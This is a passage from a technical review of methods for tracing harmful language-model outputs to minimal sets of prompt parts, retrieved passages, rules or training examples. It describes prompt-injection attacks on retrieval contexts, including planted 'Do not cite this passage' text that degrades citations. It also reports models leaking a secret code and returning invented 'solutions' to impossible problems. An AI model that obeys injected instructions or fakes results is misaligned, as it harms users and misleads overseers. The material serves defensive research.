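The advantage disappears when the final set is large. At k = n/8 the formula gives exactly n, so QuickXplain can need more tests than deletion once more than an eighth of the components are necessary. *Direct computation of diagnoses for ontology debugging* (2012) favors QuickXplain because conflicts in ontologies are usually far smaller than the ontology, but the necessary parts of a prompt may not be so small relative to the whole prompt.

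Fewer tests also leave fewer chances for a wrong verdict. If each verdict has a 2% chance of being wrong, all 127 are right about 8% of the time, and all 1,000 almost never. But a single false "yes" can make QuickXplain discard half the prompt, whereas deletion loses only one component.

Without monotonicity, QuickXplain still returns a harmful set, because it drops a block only after a test has found the remainder harmful, but the set may not be 1-minimal. For example, if the search takes the phone-number sentences in the order b, c, a, it tests {b}, {b, c}, {a, b} and {a, c}, and returns {a, c}. Running repeated deletion on the returned set fixes this with few extra tests. A set of eight parts needs at most 36 more, so about 163 tests in total are enough for a 1-minimal set of eight or fewer. The harm test can be a model's judgement. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim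 Sets* (2026), for example, combines QuickXplain with a language model that judges whether claims are consistent.

### Delta debugging

Programmers face a similar problem when a long input crashes a program. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, address it with a procedure called ddmin, short for minimizing delta debugging. Besides removing pieces, it tests each piece by itself:

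1. Divide the input into pieces, two at first, and test each piece alone. If one is harmful, discard everything else and start again with that piece.
2. If none is harmful, test what remains after removing each piece in turn. If one of these remainders is harmful, continue with it, leaving the other pieces as they are.
3. If neither step shrinks the input, double the number of pieces. Stop when every piece is a single component and no removal preserves the harm.

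An 896-line web page crashed the Mozilla browser, and ddmin reduced it to a single tag in 57 tests. ddmin takes longer when most parts of the input depend on each other. *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (Hildebrandt and Zeller, 2000) describes a 755-character C program that crashed a compiler. The first two tests cut it to 188 characters, but the next 731 tests removed only another 111.

The final set is always 1-minimal, even without monotonicity, because ddmin stops only after testing the set with each member removed in turn and finding that none of these smaller sets produces the harmful output. A single deletion pass doesn't guarantee this without monotonicity, because it may have kept a component based on a test of a much larger set.

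A 1-minimal set can still contain a smaller harmful one. Take four sentences and a harm test that searches the output for the word "swordfish":

- 1: The password is swordfish.
- 2: Spell the reply backwards.
- 3: Reply with the password.
- 4: Then reverse the letters of the reply.

If the model obeys all four sentences, the two reversals cancel and the password appears. Removing either reversal leaves the password backwards, and removing sentence 1 or 3 leaves no password to print. Only removing both reversals leaves the smaller harmful set {1, 3}. With the sentences in this order, ddmin tests the two halves, the four single sentences and the four sets of three. All ten tests produce harmless output, so ddmin returns the whole prompt. Deletion and QuickXplain also return the whole prompt.

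Guaranteeing 1-minimality can take many tests. Hildebrandt and Zeller prove a worst case of n² + 3n tests for n components. The best case is about 2 log₂ n tests, when one component is responsible and every set containing it is harmful. In their worked example, three of eight components are responsible and ddmin needs 19 tests, which is far below the worst case of 88 but more than the eight a single deletion pass would have needed.

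| Procedure | Most tests for n components, k in the result | For n = 1,000 and k = 8 | Result without monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, one pass | n | 1,000 | harmful |
| Deletion, repeated | n(n + 1)/2 | about 500,000 | harmful and 1-minimal |
| QuickXplain | 2k log₂(n/k) + 2k | about 127 | harmful |
| ddmin | n² + 3n | about 1,003,000 | harmful and 1-minimal |

The table applies only if repeating a test gives the same verdict. When a program gives no clear result, ddmin records the test as "unresolved" and keeps the component.

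### Minimizing a few-shot prompt

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) applied ddmin to a few-shot prompt, which shows a model worked examples of a task before giving it new cases. The 1,749-character example showed two programming requests broken into numbered requirements and logical formulas. The model then had to do the same for two new pairs of requests.

A shortened example counted as "preserved" only if the model's formulas matched those from the full prompt on both pairs, and matched again when the researchers repeated the run. It counted as "lost" if the model failed to produce two readable formulas for a pair, and as "unresolved" if the formulas differed or matched only the first time. The search continued from a shortened example only if it was "preserved".

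The experiment covered six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each at temperatures of 0 and 0.5. (Temperature controls how random the choice of words is.) On average, the search removed 65.3% of the characters, ranging from 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B, both at temperature 0. It most often removed notes on how one request related to the next, and tended to keep the labels that numbered the requests and requirements. Raising the temperature had no consistent effect. It increased the removable share by 11.3 percentage points for Mistral-Small-24B but reduced it by 14.7 for Qwen-2.5-32b.

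Even the most heavily reduced example kept 12.7% of its characters, which matters for the choice of procedure. If each character is a component and the prompt shrinks by the average amount, QuickXplain would need about 3,070 tests in the worst case, compared with 1,749 for one deletion pass. It could need far fewer if the surviving characters are adjacent, because a block search can then discard long stretches at once. Searching over sentences first would reduce the number of tests further.

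A shortened prompt can reproduce the original result in two runs and still be unreliable. When Alfageeh and colleagues ran each of six models ten more times on its own minimized prompt, only four reproduced the result every time at temperature 0, and three did at 0.5. A prompt that works 70% of the time passes two independent runs 49% of the time. A search that tries many candidates is therefore likely to accept some unreliable ones, so the final prompt needs to be tested with a larger set of new runs.

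The researchers also gave each minimized prompt to the other five models, which made 30 combinations of source and recipient. At temperature 0, 22 of the 30 produced readable formulas, with an average accuracy of 78.1%. At 0.5, 28 did, with an average of 75.1%. The researchers count these as successful transfers, but only about a quarter of the combinations (eight at temperature 0 and seven at 0.5) met the search's own standard of reproducing the original formulas exactly. Qwen-2.5-32b's minimized prompt from temperature 0, about 63 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), produced no readable formulas on any other model. Its prompt from temperature 0.5, about 97 tokens long, produced readable formulas on all five, with an average accuracy of 93.4%. A minimal prompt depends on the model as well as the text, so an investigator should run the search on the model that produced the harmful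 output.

The output in this study was benign, consisting of correct logical formulas for ordinary programming requests. The procedure, the three verdicts and the need for repeated runs carry over directly to a harmful output, but the removal rates don't, because they come from one worked example and two pairs of requests, with a test that required matching formulas. A test for dangerous advice would accept many different wordings, so it could be possible to remove more of the prompt. But a model trained to refuse harmful requests may produce the harmful output only if the prompt keeps framing details that are unnecessary in a formatting task. Such prompts may also contain instructions that cancel a safety rule, like sentence a in the phone-number example, in which case the harm test is not monotone.

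A search may also use a faster substitute for the real test. *SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shortens the descriptions that help a coding agent decide when to load a set of instructions. Its ddmin search removes clauses as long as a model still picks the right instructions from six candidates, a test that takes about two seconds. It then tests the shortened description in the real agent. If the description fails, it restores up to three deleted clauses, one at a time, and returns to the full description if that does not help. An investigator could likewise search on a small model and confirm the result on the large one, although the low rate of exact transfer suggests that many results would fail confirmation.

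### Tracing an output to texts in a long context

Many harmful outputs result from text the user didn't write. For example, a model may read fifty retrieved documents, one of which contains an attacker's instruction. Several methods try to find such text by scoring every passage and listing the highest-scoring ones.

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) removes random selections of passages and records the original output's probability each time. It then fits a linear model to the results, with one weight per passage, and uses each weight as that passage's score.

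*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches over groups of passages instead. It divides the passages into at most 2K groups, where K is the length of the final list. It scores each group, keeps the K highest-scoring ones, splits those in half, and repeats until every group is a single passage. One of its scores is based on the Shapley value, which is the average rise in the output's probability from adding a group when groups are added one at a time in random order. TracLLM averages only the largest fifth of these rises, because a passage that works together with another may have no effect without it.

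*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes as the model processes a new one. The method feeds the finished output back into the model, averages the weights of the five most attended tokens in each passage, and repeats this for 30 random selections of 40% of the passages. It needs access to the network's internals, so it uses an open model in place of a closed one.

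These methods were compared on an attack that inserted the same malicious instruction five times into contexts averaging between 10,614 and 18,409 words. The contexts were split into 100-word passages, and each method listed five of them. Precision is the share of listed passages that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious passages that were listed. The ranges cover three datasets.

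| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each passage in turn | 0.17–0.21 | 0.13–0.18 | 182–464 |
| Test each passage alone | 0.94–0.98 | 0.77–0.83 | 4–5 |
| ContextCite | 0.72–0.90 | 0.60–0.70 | 362–648 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 0.77–0.84 | 359–645 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96–0.99 | 0.78–0.85 | 19–44 |

Recall stays below 1 partly because some instructions are split across two passages, so more than five passages are malicious. Asking the model to cite its own sources takes less compute, but attackers can interfere with the citations. When Wang, Zou and colleagues added "Do not cite this passage" to each false document planted in a related attack, the precision of GPT-4o's citations on one dataset fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

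Removing passages one at a time gives poor results because the attack includes several copies of the instruction. If each copy is sufficient to produce the output, each is a minimal harmful set by itself, and removing one leaves four others. Testing each passage alone works well for the same reason, but it works poorly when two passages have to act together. Wang, Zou and colleagues tested such a case, with one text that stated Bob's favourite phrase and another that told the model to output it. Testing each passage alone found 14% of the malicious passages, while TracLLM found 95%. AttnTrace found 98% in Wang, Geng and colleagues' version of the experiment.

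Precision in the two-text experiment was only about 0.4 for both TracLLM and AttnTrace, because a list of five passages has to include about three irrelevant ones when only two are responsible. The user fixes the length of the list in advance, but the size of a minimal harmful set depends on the harm. The list also doesn't show how the passages combine, which determines what has to be removed. If each of the five is sufficient to cause the output, the user has to remove them all. If the output requires all five together, removing any one is enough. If it requires two of them together and the other three are irrelevant, the user has to remove one of those two.

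TracLLM's guarantee covers only two special cases: the output appears exactly when every text in some set is present, or exactly when at least one of them is. In either case, if the method uses Shapley values and K is at least the size of the set, the final list includes the whole set, though it may also contain unnecessary texts. Both cases are monotone, but neither covers the whale example, where either of two pairs of axioms is enough.

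The lists work better as removal sets. With three malicious instructions in the context, removing the five passages that TracLLM listed cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 3% on one dataset and from 96% to 2% on another. With ten instructions, a list of five passages could not cover them all, so Wang, Zou and colleagues removed the listed passages and ran the method again until the output changed. This took 2.11 runs on average and cut the success rate from 79% to 1%. An investigator who wants a minimal removal set can then put the passages back one at a time, leaving out only those whose return brings back the harmful output.

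QuickXplain could search the context directly for a minimal harmful set. A context of 11,214 words, the average for one of the datasets, has about 112 passages. If two of them are jointly responsible, the search needs about 27 tests in the worst case. Removing passages one at a time took 192 seconds on this dataset, or about 1.7 seconds per near-complete prompt, so 27 tests would take roughly 46 seconds at that rate. If the harm test is monotone, the search returns only the two responsible passages. But if an attacker has planted five copies of an instruction, each sufficient to produce the harmful output, the search returns only one copy, and the attack still works after that copy is deleted.

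## Isolating the rules behind a violation

When the components are rules, an investigator can sometimes test them without running the model meant to follow them. A solver can check rules that have been translated into logic, and a language model can judge whether rules written in ordinary sentences are consistent. But for rules in a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to a model), the evidence is how the model behaves when it acts on them. These tests can give different minimal sets for the same rules.

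### Rules translated into logic

A solver's guarantees hold for translated rules as for any other formulas, but they cover only the translation. In *From Errors to Proofs*, Sarkar (2026) had language models translate scheduling, seating and similar problems into answer set programming, a logic-based programming language. Each program contains facts that record the data, a choice rule that gives every variable one value, and constraints that forbid certain combinations. If the program has no solution, Sarkar's procedure keeps the facts and the choice rule fixed and makes one deletion pass over the constraints. This produces a minimal unsatisfiable subset, or core.

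Answer set programs are not monotone in general, because a new rule can create solutions as well as remove them. But a constraint of this kind can only remove them. Having no solution is therefore a monotone property of the set of constraints, so a single pass is enough to guarantee a minimal core.

The model then receives the core and has to decide whether one of the constraints misstates the problem and needs correcting, or all of them are faithful and the problem has no solution. In one case, the constraints for a roster of six workers over five days had no solution. Of the seven constraints in the core, one set the staffing for the final day and six limited the shifts of each worker. The model had made the staffing constraint stricter than the text required, so it relaxed that constraint and obtained a valid roster.

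The benchmark has 77 problems, 14 of them impossible. When told only that no solution existed, DeepSeek-V3.2 returned a "solution" to 11 of the 14. In the example that Sarkar traces, it weakened a correct constraint until the solver found a solution. When given the core as feedback, it returned a "solution" to only one of the 14. It had invented no solutions when asked directly, without a solver, so the uninformative feedback introduced the errors. Gemma 4 31B invented no solutions with either kind of feedback, so the evidence that cores help comes from one model.

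One impossible problem is to colour four points, all connected to each other, using only three colours, so that no two connected points match. Its core contains only the constraint that connected points must have different colours, which is correct. The connections make the problem impossible, but they can't appear in the core because they are part of the background.

Translation was the weak point. Gemma's programs gave correct results on every problem in six of the seven domains but failed on all twelve scheduling problems, which require counting across workers and days. Repair with cores fixed four of these and brought overall accuracy to 89.6%, compared with 98.7% when the same model reasoned step by step in words. Cores also reveal only some translation errors. An invented or overly strict constraint can make a program unsatisfiable and so appear in a core, but if the model drops a constraint,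 the program usually still has a solution, so there is no core to trigger a repair.

The components can also be a model's own answers. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, built a benchmark of 390 case files, 80 of them about policies and rules, with several related questions about each. For each question, the model answers that the case file entails a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Each answer of the first two kinds becomes a logical formula, and the third kind adds none. The premises of the case file are the background. When the formulas and the premises are jointly inconsistent, the solver returns a core, which need not be minimal here. The model first tries to revise its latest answer, then earlier answers in the core.

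With DeepSeek-R1, the share of question sets with consistent answers rose from 56% to 94%. Most of the gain came from detecting conflicts rather than locating them. Averaged over five models, the share was 52% without a solver, 84% when a conflicting answer reverted to "unknown", 88% when the model tried again without the core, and 91% when it tried again with the core. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and even after repair DeepSeek-R1 got 15% of individual answers wrong, or about 0.8 in an average set of five.

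Two annotators checked a sample of the translations of answers into formulas and accepted between 91% and 95%, depending on the domain. The sample is 100 cases in the text, but the counts in the table add up to 160. If 93% of translations are right and the errors are independent, all five translations in a set are right only about 70% of the time.

Other projects look for translation errors directly. *MANTRA* (2026), which builds compliance tests for tool-using agents, encodes the required checks and the environment separately in logic. A solver searches for a sequence of events on which the two encodings differ, though it will miss any mistake they share. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) turns texts such as the EU AI Act into rules, and slightly rewords the source clause to find rules that depend on its exact phrasing. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*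 (2026) uses a solver to check whether safety rules with different verdicts can apply to the same response. If the solver proves that two rules cannot, they never clash, whatever attributes the response has, but either rule may still misstate what its author meant.

All of this assumes that each condition in a rule is definitely true or false. But a condition such as "the request is about medicine" may depend on a classifier's score, and the scores for two supposedly separate categories can both exceed their thresholds on the same request. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates*, conclude that without information about which requests will occur, no algorithm can decide whether such conditions conflict.

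### A language model as the judge of consistency

If the rules remain in ordinary language, a language model can replace the solver. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) tested this on a store of twelve rules for writing code. Two models received the store and a new rule written to contradict one of them, and had to name the conflict. One model found nine of eleven such conflicts and the other found five. In all five attempts, both also missed a real conflict between a rule about preserving types and a rule about invalid input, which share no vocabulary.

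Comparing rules two at a time can miss a conflict, even with a perfect judge. Suppose there are only two shifts, and three rules require Ann and Bob, Bob and Carl, and Carl and Ann to work different ones. Any two of the rules can be satisfied together, but not all three.

He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles*, therefore ask the judge only whether a given set of claims can all be true, and leave the search to a procedure called QXR. Its input is a set of claims and a list of scopes, which are groups of claims that each have to be consistent:

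1. Ask the judge about every scope.
2. In each scope judged inconsistent, use QuickXplain to find a small conflicting set.
3. Delete a hitting set for these conflicts, built by repeatedly choosing the claim that appears in the most conflicts not yet hit.
4. Return to step 1 with the remaining claims, and stop when the judge accepts every scope.

The analysis allows for two kinds of error. The judge rejects a consistent set with probability at most α and accepts an inconsistent one with probability at most β. Let ε be the larger of the two. If ε is below one half and repeated calls err independently, the majority verdict of r calls is wrong with probability at most

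exp(−2r(½ − ε)²).

For ε = 10%, this bound guarantees an error rate below 1% with 15 calls. An exact calculation shows that five calls are enough, with an error rate of 0.86%.

The assumption that errors are independent across repeated calls is doubtful, as He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan acknowledge. A model that misreads a sentence may misread it every time, in which case a majority vote won't correct the mistake. Their experiments use a single call per query.

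The judge's verdicts may also not be monotone. An inconsistent set of sentences stays inconsistent when more are added, but the judge may catch a contradiction between two sentences and miss it among thirty. QXR starts and stops based on verdicts on whole scopes, so if the judge wrongly accepts a scope, QXR leaves the contradiction in place.

The number of calls grows in proportion to I × m × k log N, where I is the number of rounds, m the number of scopes, k the size of the largest conflict found and N the number of claims. For 30 claims in one scope and a conflict between two of them, QuickXplain's worst-case formula gives about 20 calls, while checking every pair takes 435. Any procedure needs at least nine calls to guarantee finding the pair, because eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 256 possibilities and there are 435 pairs.

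The main experiments used claims from two fact-checking datasets, VitaminC and FEVER. Each 30-claim VitaminC set had 24 to 28 compatible claims and 2 to 6 that each contradicted another claim in the set. The FEVER sets mixed 14 to 18 supported claims with up to 8 refuted ones and the evidence against them. For comparison, each model also received the whole set at once, with a direct request for the largest consistent subset. In the table, precision is the share of retained claims that belong to the correct subset, and recall is the share of the correct subset that the method retained. Each cell gives the result of the direct request first, then the result of QXR.

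| Model | VitaminC precision | VitaminC recall | FEVER precision | FEVER recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.85 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.81 → 0.98 |
| Claude 4 | 0.96 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.98 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.83 → 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 → 0.97 | 0.73 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.93 → 1.00 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| Mistral Large | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.98 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 0.78 → 0.99 |

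QXR's advantage is that it deletes far fewer good claims, but its scores are less impressive when compared with deleting nothing. If 26 of the 30 claims in a VitaminC set are good, keeping all 30 gives a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 1, which combine into an F1 score of 0.93. QXR scored 0.96 to 0.98, and four of the five models scored below 0.93 when asked directly. On the same assumption, about 0.7 to 1.7 of the four contradicting claims survive QXR on average, either because the judge accepted a set that was still inconsistent or because QXR deleted the wrong member of a contradictory pair. Results were also much weaker on synthetic data that included conflicts among three sentences, where QXR raised the F1 score only from 0.64 to 0.72.

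These experiments barely test the hitting-set step. They treat all the claims as one scope, so each round finds one conflict and deletes one of its members. Suppose the conflicts are {a, b, c} and {a, d, e}. A procedure given both conflicts at once can delete only a, but one that finds them one at a time may delete b and then d. When several scopes yield q conflicts in the same round, the greedy choice in step 3 deletes at most 1 + ln q times as many claims as the smallest hitting set contains. For ten conflicts, this limit is about 3.3 times.

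### Rules that a model acts on

An inconsistency in a system prompt may have nothing to do with a harmful output, and a rule that contradicts no other can cause one. Consider a prompt with three rules:

- Answer in exactly five sentences.
- Answer in at least ten sentences.
- Include the customer's home address in every answer.

A consistency check returns the two rules about length. If the harm is disclosing the address, a deletion search on the model's outputs returns the address rule, assuming the model obeys that rule. A solver would also return the address rule if the background included a ban on disclosing addresses, but that result would not show whether the model had acted on the rule.

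Even when a contradiction does affect the output, finding it doesn't show which rule the model will follow. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added contradictory requirements to 100 instructions. When asked about the conflicts, GPT-4o recognised them with an average F1 score of 84.9%. But when it had to carry out instructions with one or two conflicts, it answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. The models tested were more likely to meet a requirement if it came later in the instruction. A solver ignores the order of the rules, so it can return the same core for two prompts that produce different outputs.

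Many systems try to settle such conflicts with a ranking. The operator's instructions outrank the user's, which outrank earlier conversation and text returned by tools. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, examined cases in which a model wrongly followed the lower-ranked instruction. An evaluator model read the written reasoning and assigned each violation to the first step that had failed:

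- *Identification*: the reasoning omits or misstates a relevant instruction.
- *Resolution*: the reasoning includes the relevant instructions but misses the conflict or gives priority to the wrong one.
- *Realization*: the reasoning resolves the conflict correctly, but the answer violates the decision anyway.

The experiments placed zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between a system instruction and a conflicting user request. Each distance had 541 examples about matters such as format and word choice, and 1,860 about safety. On the format examples, violations generally increased with distance, and a larger share of Gemma 4 31B's and Qwen3.6-35B's failures occurred at identification. On the safety examples, Qwen mostly failed at resolution and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at realization. In one realization failure, a model wrote in its reasoning that the answer must not contain a secret access code,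 but then included the code in a pseudocode version of the system instructions.

A search for a minimal harmful set cannot distinguish these failures. In another of the paper's tests, the system prompt requires English and the user asks for French. If a French answer counts as the harm, the search deletes the English rule, finds that the answer is still French, and ends with only the user's request. The result is the same whether the model overlooked the English rule, ranked it too low or failed to carry out its own decision, because a deletion search keeps the material that led to the output and discards any rule that should have prevented it.

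Holding the English rule fixed as background changes the result. With one harmless exchange between the rule and the request, Gemma 4 31B answered in English 61.7% of the time, and with eight it never did. If the harm test uses a 50% threshold, the request is harmless after one exchange and harmful after eight, so a minimal harmful set would contain some of the harmless exchanges as well as the request. Whatever their content, these exchanges contribute to the violation by separating the request from the rule.

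At every distance, the same model could detect the conflict almost perfectly when asked to look for it. Kariyappa and Suh used this ability by having models check their draft answers against higher-ranked instructions and rewrite the drafts if necessary. Across three models, this cut violations on the format examples by 81% to 99%. In tests with attackers who adapted their requests to the model's replies, some attacks still succeeded, even though a separate check of the input flagged nearly all of these.

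### Ranked rules and exceptions

The harm test can fail to be monotone even if a model follows the ranking perfectly. Kariyappa and Suh define the active instructions as those that do not conflict with any higher-ranked instruction. Adding an instruction can therefore make another one inactive. Suppose a verified doctor asks a medical assistant for the dose of a drug, and the rules, from lowest to highest rank, are:

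- r1: Answer all questions about medicines.
- r2: Never state a dose.
- r3: State doses to verified doctors.

With r1 alone, the assistant should state the dose. Adding r2 removes that conclusion, and adding the exception, r3, restores it. In classical logic, adding r2 would only introduce a contradiction.

Now suppose the harm is stating the dose, perhaps because doctors are not reliably verified. The minimal harmful sets are {r1} and {r3}, so the only minimal hitting set is {r1, r3}. Deleting both rules stops the harm, but the hitting-set calculation misses a smaller repair. Deleting r3 alone also stops the harm, because r2 then overrides r1.

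An editor can avoid the problem by writing each exception into the rules it affects. Here r1 would become "Answer all questions about medicines, but state doses only to verified doctors", and r2 would become "Never state a dose to anyone else". No rule then overrides another, and the ordinary theory applies. However, the exception is no longer a separate component, so the search cannot remove it on its own.

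The editor also has to decide whether a rule that has been overridden can still override others. Suppose r3 only lifts the ban for doctors, without telling the assistant to state the dose. On an everyday reading, r1 then applies again. Under Kariyappa and Suh's definition, r1 stays inactive because it conflicts with the higher-ranked r2, even though r2 is itself inactive. Whether the three rules are harmful depends on which reading the editor uses.

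A model may not have a fixed ranking of rules. In *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue, without experiments, that a model's priorities can change with the context and can even form a circle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. If all three rules are present and conflict, each is outranked by another, so none is active under the definition above. Deleting A would make B active, so deleting a rule to stop one behaviour could cause a different one.

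## Finding training examples whose removal stops the behaviour

Tracing a harmful output to training examples uses the same yes-or-no tests as tracing it to parts of a prompt, but each test needs at least one new fine-tuning run. Paulo and colleagues used twelve runs per test, so one deletion pass over their 5,900 examples of bad career advice would take 70,800 runs. Even with faster computers, the effect of a single example would be too small to measure. If every example contributed equally to the misalignment rate of 45%, each would account for less than 0.01 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to that size would take about 43 million answers.

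Researchers therefore estimate each example's effect from one trained model, rank the examples by these estimates, and retrain only after removing the top-ranked ones.

### Influence scores

The usual estimate is an influence score, which comes from the effect of giving one example slightly more weight in training. Let θ be the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), θ̂ their values after training, L(z, θ) the loss on example z, and φ(θ) a number that measures the behaviour. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, set out the standard derivation, which supposes that training has reached the lowest possible average loss:

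1. The gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) is a list with one number per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss on z rises as that parameter increases. At θ̂ the gradients of all the examples average to zero, since otherwise a further step could lower the loss.
2. Give example z a small extra weight ε. Its gradient now adds a push of ε∇L(z, θ̂) that nothing cancels.
3. The parameters move until the gradients balance again. The distance depends on the Hessian H, a table of how fast each entry of the average gradient changes as each parameter changes. The move is −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂), which is long in directions where the loss is nearly flat and short where it curves steeply.
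4. Multiplying this move by ∇φ(θ̂), the gradient of the behaviour, gives the change in φ. Dividing by ε gives the influence score:

I(z) = −∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

If φ measures harm, a positive score means that extra weight on z increases the harm. Each of n examples has a weight of 1/n in the average loss, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n, which changes φ by about −I(z)/n. For a group R, the usual estimate is the sum of the separate changes:

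−(1/n) Σ I(z), over all z in R.

The sum can be wrong even in a very simple model. Suppose the model is a single number fitted to ten data points by least squares, so θ̂ is their average, and let φ be θ̂ itself. If the average is 5 and one of the points is 14, the formula predicts that removing this point lowers the average by 0.9, but the true drop is 1. In general, the formula gives (n − k)/n of the true change when k of the n points are removed, which is 90% for one point in ten but only 50% for half the data. The ranking is still correct in this model, but in a neural network, interactions between examples can make the ranking wrong too.

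The derivation also requires that the loss have a single lowest point, which isn't true of neural networks, and that the Hessian be small enough to invert. For seven billion parameters, the Hessian has 49 quintillion entries. Paulo and colleagues computed scores using only the small set of parameters that their fine-tuning had added, and approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC, which builds it from much smaller matrices. A simpler score, which leaves out the Hessian and measures how closely two gradients point in the same direction, worked almost as well.

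A count of harmful answers can't serve as the behaviour φ because it has no gradient. Paulo and colleagues therefore weighted the gradient of each sampled answer by how far its alignment score lay from the average for the same question. This cancels out features common to all the answers, such as being in English.

Kowal and colleagues measure φ inside the network instead. They look for a direction in its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", and score examples by their influence on the strength of that direction. They also derive two faster versions. The first leaves out the Hessian and the terms that link activations to parameters, and compares activations to measure how much more strongly the training answer expresses the trait than the answer the model would have written itself. The second also leaves out the model's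 own answer. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with ordinary influence functions, 142 with the first version and 57 with the second. But the second can give high scores to examples that resemble what the model already writes, from which it has little left to learn.

### The smallest removal that flips a prediction

In 2023, Yang and colleagues used influence scores to search for the smallest removal that flips a classifier's decision. Economists had independently developed a similar procedure to check whether published findings depended on a small part of the data. The search has five steps:

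1. For each training example, estimate how much its removal would change the predicted probability.
2. Sort the examples, putting those that move the probability furthest towards the threshold first.
3. Add examples to the removal set in this order until the current probability plus the estimated changes crosses the threshold. If it never does, report that no set was found.
4. Adjust the parameters as if the set were gone, recompute the scores of its members, and look for a smaller set among them. Repeat until the set stops shrinking, which took 2.3 passes on average.
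5. Retrain without the set to check that the decision really flips.

If the estimated changes were exact and added up, step 3 would find a removal set of the smallest possible size, because no other group of k examples has a larger total than the top k. The table compares stopping after one pass with repeating step 4, for classifiers whose inputs came from the language model BERT. The percentages are shares of all test items, and the sizes are averages over the sets found.

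| Task | Set found | Flip confirmed, one pass | Flip confirmed, repeated | Size, one pass | Size, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 79% | 76% | 72% | 484 | 303 |
| Essay grades | 9% | 9% | 8% | 484 | 135 |
| Emotions | 83% | 78% | 71% | 524 | 327 |
| Hate speech | 53% | 49% | 44% | 546 | 239 |
| Tweet sentiment | 90% | 73% | 68% | 858 | 569 |

Recomputing the scores made the sets 34% to 72% smaller, but fewer of them worked. A set whose estimated effect only just crosses the threshold leaves no margin for error in the estimate. On the essays, the search usually went through all the training data without reaching the threshold.

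A confirmed flip proves that the set is a removal set, but not that it is minimal. Even checking that no single member is superfluous requires returning each one in turn and retraining, which takes 569 runs for an average tweet set. That is practical for the classifiers in this study, all regularized logistic regressions, because they train quickly. Their training loss also has a single lowest point, as the derivation requires. Even for these models, several different sets may flip the same decision.

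The aim was to help people contest automated decisions. For example, one classifier wrongly denied an A to an essay about a brave cyclist. According to the search, removing a single training essay, about the mood of a memoir, would have reversed that decision. The student could argue that the memoir essay was irrelevant.

Another approach is to relabel examples instead of removing them. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) adapts the formula by subtracting an example's gradient under its old label and adding its gradient under the new one. Relabelling needs fewer examples because each change removes evidence for one answer and adds evidence for the other. The average set had 49 examples on hate speech, compared with 412 for removal, and 67 on loan defaults, compared with 440. However, the estimates were less reliable. With BERT inputs, the method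 found a set for every tweet, but retraining confirmed only 68% of the flips. For essays, it found sets for 76% and flipped 39%. Relabelled examples also stay in the training data, so a set that flips a prediction when relabelled may not flip it when removed.

### Filtering bad advice

Paulo and colleagues tested influence scores on a much larger network and a much broader behaviour. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on the career advice, ranked the 5,900 examples by influence, and retrained without 1,180 (20%) of them. They compared this ranking with one from WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers. WildGuard classed every example as harmful, so they ranked the examples by its confidence.

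| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | no significant change |
| 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

The influence scores clearly contain information about the effects of the examples, and they contain more of it than the harmfulness ratings do. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of updates constant made little difference. The order also held through the middle of the ranking. When the researchers trained separate models on each tenth of the examples, more influential tenths generally produced more misalignment. The top tenth gave a rate 20 points above that of a random tenth, and the bottom tenth a rate 20 points below it. (The rise to almost 55% means that the least influential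 examples were holding the rate down, which a monotone harm test may not allow.)

However, removing the most influential 20% of the data does not stop the behaviour. The remaining 80% still counts as harmful at a threshold of 30%, because many subsets of the data are each sufficient to produce the behaviour. Training on a random 5%, or 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all 5,900. If every group of that size were harmful and the test were monotone, stopping the harm would require removing more than 95% of the data.

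A smaller removal set works only if training on the remaining examples produces the behaviour unusually rarely for a group of that size. Training on 5% of the data gave rates of the behaviour from about 20% to 60%, depending on which examples were selected. With a threshold of 30%, the selection with the lowest rate counts as harmless, so the other 95% of the examples form a removal set. There may be a smaller one somewhere between 20% and 95% of the ranking, but even a model trained only on the least influential 20% of examples became misaligned.

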